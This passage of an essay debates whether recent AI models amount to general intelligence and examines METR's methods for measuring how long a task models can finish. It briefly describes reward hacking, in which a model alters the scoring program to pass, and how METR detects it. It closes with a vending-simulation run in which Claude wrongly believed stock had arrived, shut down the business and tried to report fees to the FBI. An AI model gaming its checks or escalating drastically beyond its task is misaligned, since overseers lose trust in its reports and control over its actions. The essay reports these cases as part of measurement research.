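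Other failures were harder to excuse. In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but the smaller version of o1 subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across many such problems, accuracy fell by about a third for GPT-4o and by less than a fifth for the preview version of o1. A child might also be fooled, but a system that understood the problems as well as its original scores implied should have lost very little accuracy.

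Training on the test could have inflated those original scores. Marcus and Davis complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many law exams GPT-4 had seen. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested for this problem in school mathematics by writing more than a thousand new problems in the style of a popular public test. Several smaller models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models did about equally well on both. Leaked questions therefore explain some of the scores people quoted at the time, but not the ability of GPT-4-class models to solve problems of this kind.

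Those results are now out of date. According to results collected by AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness. With software that preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a stronger, unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra then helped formalise and verify it.

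These results make it hard to maintain that language models only repeat what they have seen. Before Astra, Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted the proofs then available as rapid search through existing techniques, on isolated and sometimes obscure problems. The objection about obscurity would not apply to a proof about Navier–Stokes. However, outside researchers doubt some of the newer scores, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports their warning that Astra's records rely on heavy prompt optimisation.

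These later advances don't show that o1 was already general intelligence. The 2024 models could attempt a wide range of short written tasks, including some new ones, but small changes in wording could still cause mistakes. They could fairly be called competent in the way a promising trainee is, whose work still has to be checked before other people rely on it.

### Whether the missing abilities were necessary

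To refute premise 3, a critic has to show that an ability the models lacked is part of general intelligence, or that no system could be general without it. Defenders usually respond by describing an intelligent being that lacks the ability. Chen and colleagues give the examples of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

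In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Will Conner points out that Hawking had a body and pursued goals throughout his life. He also objects that an alien on the radio may show intelligence without showing *general* intelligence, which might require a system to form new goals when circumstances change. Daniel Story, another philosopher, notes that the comment defines AGI by what humans can do and then dismisses the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, the definition includes it. Chen and colleagues could reply that their definition requires only "almost all cognitive tasks", but they would then need to explain which tasks a system may skip.

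Their answer about data has a similar gap. Two chess masters may play equally well even if one needed ten times as long to learn. That difference is irrelevant to how strongly they play, but under Chollet's definition it is a difference in intelligence.

David Duffy, another commenter, compares language models with neurological patients, including people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have great trouble forming new memories and may still be generally intelligent. These patients are a better example than the alien because they exist. But a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome has a body and decades of earlier experience, and Hawking could remember what happened yesterday. Each example shows at most that a mind can lack one ability and still be generally intelligent if it has the rest. No human case is much like a 2024 model, which had no body, no lasting memory of its work and few goals beyond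 the current request.

### From o3 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI previewed o3 two weeks after Kazemi's post. In its most expensive setting, it scored 87.5% on Chollet's original ARC puzzles, where GPT-4o had scored about 5%. Fortune (2024) reported that some people immediately asked whether o3 was AGI and that Chollet said unequivocally that it was not. The model still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. After its public release in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen seriously claimed in writing that o3 was AGI.

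Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by" with surprisingly little effect on society, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, also believed that society might have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it, according to an interview published in August 2026 (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam*).

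A month later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman predicted that people would eventually date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and possibly to this model. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets this as a claim about history rather than a measurement. By comparison, the first smartphone began an era although it lacked most of what phones do now. Brockman also described AGI as more of a mission or a spiritual concept, which is candid but gives no way to test whether a model is AGI.

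On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more graphics chips (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). Huang had already declared AGI twice, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). One of those declarations came on a podcast in March, where he took AGI to mean an AI that could create a company worth a billion dollars (Kahn, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, 2026). He didn't mention that test or any other in the September post.

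Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He did, since Nvidia sells the chips, but he could still be right. The lack of a definition is the more serious complaint, because without one no result could show that Huang is wrong.

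Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, agreed that AGI had not arrived but called the models astounding. Halperin had asked GPT-5.6 to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but Halperin had to supervise it for three hours. Because the model was not Astra, the story is better evidence about the months before the announcement than about the announcement.

### Who moved the goalposts

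Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Marcus and Davis called the *Noema* essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting", and the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the same charge in a podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023). Forrester makes the charge against Marcus, who helped develop one definition of AGI and then argued from a list of ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

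People have now applied the AGI label to ChatGPT, o1, o3 and GPT-6 Astra. Different people made these claims using different definitions, so the later claims don't show that the earlier ones were wrong. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have no reason to retract theirs, since on their view Astra is to ChatGPT what a modern computer is to ENIAC. Agüera y Arcas has since gone further and now argues that language models have real intelligence, not an imitation of it, according to a summary by MIT's Poggio Lab.

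Repeated announcements of AGI are harder to reconcile when one person makes them. If AI could already do in March 2026 what Huang meant by AGI, then AGI could not arrive in September unless he had changed what he meant. Statements from people at OpenAI conflict less sharply. Kazemi thought AGI existed by the time of o1, while Brockman expected people to look back and date it to around Astra, almost two years later. Both can be right only if Brockman was using a higher standard.

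It is fair to judge the critics by what they asked for before the models appeared. OpenAI's charter, Chollet's definition and Marcus's five tasks all date from 2022 or earlier. No 2024 model qualified as AGI under any of them, so nobody had to raise a standard to deny that GPT-4o or o1 was AGI. The best evidence that critics did raise their standards is the Turing test. For decades people used it as shorthand for human-level machine intelligence, but when GPT-4.5 passed a version of it in 2025, few sceptics changed their minds. Philosophers had rejected the test long before any machine could pass it, but much of the public had not.

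A new test can apply the same standard as the old one, just as a school can replace a leaked exam without changing what it expects pupils to know. ARC Prize, which runs Chollet's benchmarks, has made each version harder, and it cautions that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. That is consistent as long as critics can still name some result that would persuade them. Marcus has named one, but he changed the threshold from three tasks out of five in 2022 to eight out of ten on the later list, which he drew up with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage. No 2024 model is known to have reached either threshold, so the change doesn't affect the verdict on o1, though it could affect the verdict on a 2026 model.

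## How the length of a task is measured

Testing the complaint that models cannot finish projects lasting weeks requires a way to measure how long a project is. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It uses these times to work out a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

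### Long tasks, long runs and long lists

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often take it to mean that a model can work alone for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes. A confused agent could also run for a week on something that would take a programmer an afternoon. Readers therefore can't infer Claude Fable 5.2's horizon from Anthropic's description of it as able to run engineering work for days.

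In a long task, the later parts depend on the earlier ones, so many short tasks don't add up to a long one. Somebody debugging a complicated system, for example, may find that each repair exposes a new fault, which makes sense only to a person who knows what has already failed. By contrast, METR gives the example of a thousand maths problems that take an hour each. A thousand people could solve them in parallel, so METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A multi-week task, in this sense, is one connected piece of work that would take a skilled person at least 80 working hours. The distinction is blurry in practice, since companies divide large software projects among teams, though somebody still has to make the pieces fit together.

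### From tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and converting data between formats by inferring the rules from examples takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on graphics chips. Software scores every task. METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 and keeps most of them private, so the answers are less likely to appear in training data.

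METR hires skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they do the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. They made more than 800 attempts at tasks in the original suite, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times only, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, while the ordinary average would be two hours and 20 minutes. If nobody has tried a task, or everyone who tried it failed, a researcher or outside expert estimates the time.

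The model then attempts the same tasks in a harness, up to a limit on tokens and time. It may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so METR repeats each task, about eight times in the original study and six times now. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Where the scoring software gives a number, METR sets a pass mark from human results. For the eight-hour machine-learning tasks, the pass mark was the average score people reached after seven to nine hours.

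A model can get a passing score without doing the work, for example by altering the program that does the scoring. This is called a reward hack. METR searches for these runs with language models, keywords and manual reading. Several people then review the suspicious ones and correct the scores.

The last step is to fit a curve for each model. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

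$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2 (h/t)}}$$

When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. $\beta$ sets the steepness: each time tasks double in length, the odds of failure grow by a factor of $e^\beta$. An algorithm finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives each task in a family of $n$ similar tasks a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that 20 variants of one puzzle don't swamp the rest. The horizon for any other success rate $p$ comes from turning the formula round:

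$$t_p = h \cdot 2^{-\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)/\beta}$$

The average $\beta$ on METR's original suite was roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). With that value, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes and would succeed on about 35% of four-hour tasks.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Employers also can't use a 50% horizon to decide which jobs to hand over, because some are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. In a note that METR (2026) published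 in January, Thomas Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, which is more than METR's whole suite contains.

### Why errors add up

A chain of 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of going right, has only a 36% chance of going right throughout. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's results. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of human working time, however far it has already got. Its chance of surviving a task of length $t$ is then

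$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is its 50% horizon. The formula is the same as for radioactive decay, and $T_{50}$ works as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why a model that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to produce two days' work.

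To find the 80% horizon, set $S(t)$ to 0.8:

$$T_{80} = T_{50} \log_2 (1/0.8) \approx 0.32\, T_{50}$$

The 99% horizon is only about one seventieth of $T_{50}$.

An 80-hour task is two weeks of full-time work. For a model with a 30-minute horizon, it lasts 160 half-lives, and the chance of success is about one in $10^{48}$. With a 16-hour horizon, it lasts five half-lives, and the chance is 1 in 32, or about 3%. By this reckoning, a model needs a horizon about three times the length of a project to have an 80% chance of finishing it. For the 80-hour task, that is 80/0.32, or roughly 250 hours, which is more than six working weeks.

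The assumption that one error ends the attempt is too strict for an agent that can notice a failed test and repair its code. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that in 12 of 31 cases, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work. o1 did so in 2 of 32, though it more often gave up too early. People also do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. In METR's timings, they succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but the observed rate was above 20%.

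Hamilton (2026) therefore tried a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which one can write as

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

With $k = 1$, this is Ord's formula. With $k$ below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. These results convinced Ord that the constant failure rate was probably wrong, as he writes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

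For the 80-hour task, the choice of curve matters a great deal:

| | Constant failure rate | Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | METR's logistic curve, $\beta = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with a 30-minute horizon | 1 in $10^{48}$ | 1 in 2 million | 1.2% |
| Chance of success with a 16-hour horizon | 3% | 16% | 20% |
| Horizon needed for 80% success | 250 hours | 530 hours | 400 hours |

Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fitted the data about equally well, with each fitting better for seven models. If either curve is right, the 3% figure is pessimistic. But both curves also imply that reliable success is harder to reach, because they predict more failures on tasks that are short compared with the horizon.

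Hamilton's result doesn't establish that agents recover from mistakes as they work. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and the others are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Agents would then complete about 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that matched the one-hour figure would give only 4% at ten hours. The example involves no error repair, and nearly all the successes at ten hours come from the easy tasks.

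Ord's formula also treats a step as equally hard in short and long tasks. Zhao tested this with two open reasoning models on an artificial task whose steps a program could check individually. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the early steps that the shorter and longer versions shared. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists that the models had to consult. So an agent may get better at recovering from errors while length itself makes each step harder, and scores taken only at the end of a task can't separate the two effects.

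### Tidy tasks and unfamiliar code

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and the model doesn't have to deal with colleagues. Most projects that take a person months are messier. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes during the work. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. They also found that performance improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the less messy ones. This supports the trend, but it doesn't show whether a model with a 16-hour horizon can do 16 hours of ordinary office work.

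Kwa points out in a note for METR that developers can use any task with an automatic score for reinforcement learning, so models get a lot of practice at this kind of work. In follow-up research, METR found that models performed substantially worse when it scored their work holistically instead of by algorithm. No task in the suite Kwa described has the model working back and forth with a person, so there is no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean working for three years with a manager's usual feedback or doing the whole job alone.

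METR has since tried to meet the objection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest evaluations on 20 November. They include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support the critics' view that work that calls for judgement remains harder for models than work that a program can check.

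A second objection is that the people METR times lack an employee's knowledge of the code, the customers and why earlier attempts failed. On a small set of real problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. A task rated at 16 hours on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced maintainer between one and three hours. METR accepts the objection and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. The ratio probably shrinks on very long tasks, because a newcomer who spends a month on a program gets to know it, so dividing an 80-hour task by 18 could underestimate the time a maintainer would need.

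The time a task takes people can also be a poor guide to how difficult it is for models. Models' horizons for computer work that relies on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen badly. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price, which should roughly track the hours involved, and how often a model succeeded. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison across fields if more than half the models have a $\beta$ below 0.25, because doubling a task's length then hardly changes the odds of failure and any horizon calculated from the data would be misleadingly precise.

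### How firm the numbers are

METR calculates its error bars by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve each time. Its January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the 95% interval ran from under two hours to more than 20. Kwa admitted having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The data is weakest for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which describes the January 2026 suite, lists 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. No task was longer than about 30 hours, and by May METR was warning that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates within that range. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when it moved to this suite.

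In an analysis METR (2026) published in March, Alexander Barry calculated that 80% of METR's estimated task lengths were within a factor of four of the true length. METR has likely overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower their 50% horizons by about 30%, but Barry couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

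Barry also found that removing a model's failures on easy tasks can shorten its 50% horizon. When he altered the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted logistic curve shallow, and with few long tasks to constrain it, the shallow curve crossed 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper.

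Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% figures are also off by about a factor of ten. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so the length at which a model solves 80% of all tasks is much shorter than the length at which it has an 80% chance on a typical task. Both are reasonable measures, but a reader looking for one can easily get the other.

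Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question a more basic assumption, that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that infers how hard each exam question is from who answers it correctly. Slightly simplified, their main version is

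$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta\,\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$, $\theta_i$ is the difficulty of task $i$, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. The term $\varepsilon_i$ allows for tasks that are harder or easier than expected from their length. METR's curve is equivalent to making $f$ a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data.

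The fitted spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task was barely harder for the models than a 3-minute one. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o's horizon was in the flat stretch, so small differences between models of that generation mean little. For the strongest models in the data, the spline and METR's curve almost coincide.

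On all 12 measures they tried, Nguyen and Fithian's version was better than their baseline, a variant of METR's curve, at predicting results it had not been fitted to. They don't dispute the exponential growth in horizons. Their estimates of the models' ability, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, which suggests that METR's graph is a good record of progress even where its unit of hours is doubtful. They also warn that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond METR's tasks. Two-week projects could be hardly more difficult than two-day ones, or far more difficult, and only results on such projects can show which.

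In late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) separately checked the human times. It recalculated the horizons to allow for failed human attempts, tasks that few people had tried and tasks that nobody had finished. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because someone who gives up after six hours would need more than six hours to finish the task. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

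Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves because they are unaffected by an error that is proportionally the same for every task. If the people METR timed had all taken twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. A percentage error that grows with task length is more serious because it can change the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which might have this effect.

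In judging whether a model can do multi-week work, its horizon matters more than how fast that horizon is growing, and an error in the horizon can produce a much larger error in the predicted chance of success. If a horizon measured at 16 hours were really 7 hours, Ord's original formula would put the chance of finishing an 80-hour task at about 0.03%, compared with 22% if the horizon were really 37 hours.

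## How long a task models can finish

### From minutes to a working week

Models released in 2024 had time horizons well under an hour. On METR's original suite, GPT-4o had a 50% horizon of about nine minutes. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 18 minutes, and the October version reached 28. The strongest model on general release that year, o1, reached 39 minutes. At 80% reliability, o1's horizon was roughly eight minutes.

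In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues calculated that the length of task the best available model could finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024, and results from later models confirmed this.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | 28 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
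| o3 | April 2025 | About an hour and a half |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026, when tested | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

METR changed its tasks twice over this period, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Without adjusting for those changes, the length of task models can finish doubled about six times in the 21 months from o1 to GPT-6 Astra, or once every three and a half months. On Nguyen and Fithian's curve, 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute ones, so the tripling between GPT-4o and the upgraded Claude took less improvement than a later tripling would.

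These horizons are all for software work. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

By the spring of 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. Its 95% interval for the task length at which an early version of Mythos Preview would succeed half the time ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. On 8 May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, there are almost no failures from which to estimate that halfway point. METR could still have used the suite to show that a new model was much better than Mythos Preview, but not to measure how much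 better it was.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR employee in early 2026, looks at the 19 software tasks in one METR dataset that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The piece concludes that agents would probably complete more than half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. This was correct, according to METR's later figures.

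### METR's November update

Kinniment and colleagues published new METR tasks to address the shortage on 20 November 2026. The longest would take a person about 200 hours, or five working weeks. With these tasks included, the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, but the interval allows for anything from about fivefold to about fiftyfold.

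*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person a working week. METR's own naive extrapolation predicts that the horizon will reach the length of METR's longest tasks in July 2027. Going from 40 hours to 200 takes 2.3 doublings, which is a little over eight months at the central estimate of the doubling time, five months at the fast end of the interval and eleven at the slow end.

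The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that progress will continue at the same pace and that a five-week task is harder than a one-week task by about as much as the shorter tasks would suggest. Even if both assumptions are right, a model that reaches 200 hours will still fail half of the tasks of that length. Most of the lengths at this end of the scale are also likely to be estimates, because it is expensive to pay several people to spend five weeks each on one test question.

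Models did worse where feedback was slow or unclear, as when they failed to design useful evaluations for METR's staff. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, links this to training, because reinforcement learning is easier to apply to programming or mathematics than to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined and may take a long time to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

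Scoring a philosophical argument takes a person minutes, and the models were still worse at it than people, so task length doesn't really explain this weakness. But a long project usually contains many such judgements, and a model that is weak at them will tend to do worse on real projects than its horizon suggests.

### Success rates on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

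According to the same report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a one-line correction or the rescue of a failing task, but either way somebody had to be paying attention. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output.

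In November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%. OpenAI cautions that the figures depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Researchers who trust their agents more will delegate harder tasks, which lowers the success rate, but they may also have learned which requests are a waste of time, which raises it. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each session had succeeded and estimated how long the work would have taken a person. OpenAI excluded sessions from that report if their outcome was uncertain.

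Success rates vary widely between kinds of work, so an average can mislead. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. The type of job is a better guide than its length to whether an agent can do it.

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own staff's work. In February 2026, the senior researcher Anson Ho tried to automate parts of his job, and the AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the larger version that followed in October. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and a model has to find the relevant background and use the right tools, as an employee would. People mark the result against a rubric based on what Epoch would accept from a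 human. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%.

In November Hong repeated the exercise with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. No model met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models met its standard for a contractor at analysing a data centre.

A score of 82% with no passes makes sense for work that somebody has to use. A research plan can have the right format, sensible background and a realistic schedule, and still be useless because it addresses the wrong question. The test is limited because Epoch is one small research group, its staff wrote the standard, and the work they find routine may depend unusually heavily on taste. It is still better evidence about office work than METR's original suite, because nobody chose its tasks for being easy to score.

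### Whether benchmark horizons overstate ability

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) thinks that these real-world figures discredit the famous charts. Naam uses a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, to estimate its horizon, the length of METR task it should complete 80% of the time. Naam then compares this with the task length at which agents inside OpenAI and Google succeed 80% of the time. For matching models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, are 111 and 114 times as long as the internal ones.

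In another of Naam's charts, the frontier at the start of September is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or an extension of METR's trend implies. Naam does not blame METR, whose benchmarks predate such data, and acknowledges that METR has been trying to make its tasks more realistic.

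Naam's addendum lists three replies from critics: the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the data, and some of the tasks may have been impossible.

The complaint about the index doesn't explain much of the gap, which is about as large without the index. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. With METR's usual slope, that means an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes.

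Anthropic's position is harder to assess because, as Naam complains, the company has not released comparable data. METR studied its internal work in early November and found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, but the published version was heavily redacted. To explain a factor of 33, a lead would have to be about five doublings, or 18 months at the doubling rate METR measured. Such a lead is hard to believe because Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models share the top of Epoch's index.

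A much better reply is that some of the tasks were impossible. Suppose that nobody could have done 15% of what researchers asked for, because the request was confused or the idea behind it was wrong. To reach 80% overall, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks. With METR's slope, this would cut its 80% horizon to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, but its 50% horizon only to two thirds. Naam's choice of 80% is reasonable for anyone deciding what to delegate, but a few impossible requests distort the comparison more at 80% than at 50%.

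OpenAI and METR may also measure task length differently. METR's times are for people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own software. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a one-hour task by OpenAI's measure might take 5 to 18 hours by METR's. Allowing for this would reduce a ratio of 33 to between two and seven. Together, the two corrections could account for most of the gap, but both rest on guesses about data that only OpenAI has, and the 5-to-18 range comes from a handful of tasks.

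OpenAI's figures don't clearly show slow growth either. On METR's curve, a rise from 23% to 46% at a fixed task length corresponds to about 1.7 doublings of the horizon. Over seven months, that is about one doubling every four months, close to METR's estimate. Naam's slower trend could also be correct. If agents were getting better at long tasks while a fairly constant share of short requests kept failing for reasons that have little to do with ability, the 50% horizon would rise quickly and the 80% horizon would hardly move.

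Naam is right that an employer should not expect a model with a reported 80% horizon of a day to finish a day of ordinary work four times out of five. The claim that progress is much slower than METR's chart suggests has weaker support.

### What goes wrong in long work

A long project produces more text than fits in the context window, and the summaries that replace older material can omit the reasons for earlier decisions. The agent may then retry a repair that already failed, or remove a line of code that was there to prevent a crash. Developers try to limit this by giving the model an external memory, where it writes notes to read later. These notes can't supply information the agent never had, such as a customer's habits or what a colleague agreed to in conversation.

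Forgetting can't fully explain why models fail at long tasks. In early 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave models a simulated vending-machine business to run. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of two dollars. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and on average made more money than the one person who tried. But every model had runs that collapsed, and the collapses had no clear connection to when the context window filled up. In one run, Claude assumed that an order had arrived because the expected date had come. It tried to stock the machine with goods it did not have, decided that the business had failed, and announced that it was closing. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, Claude tried to report the charges to the FBI as a financial crime.

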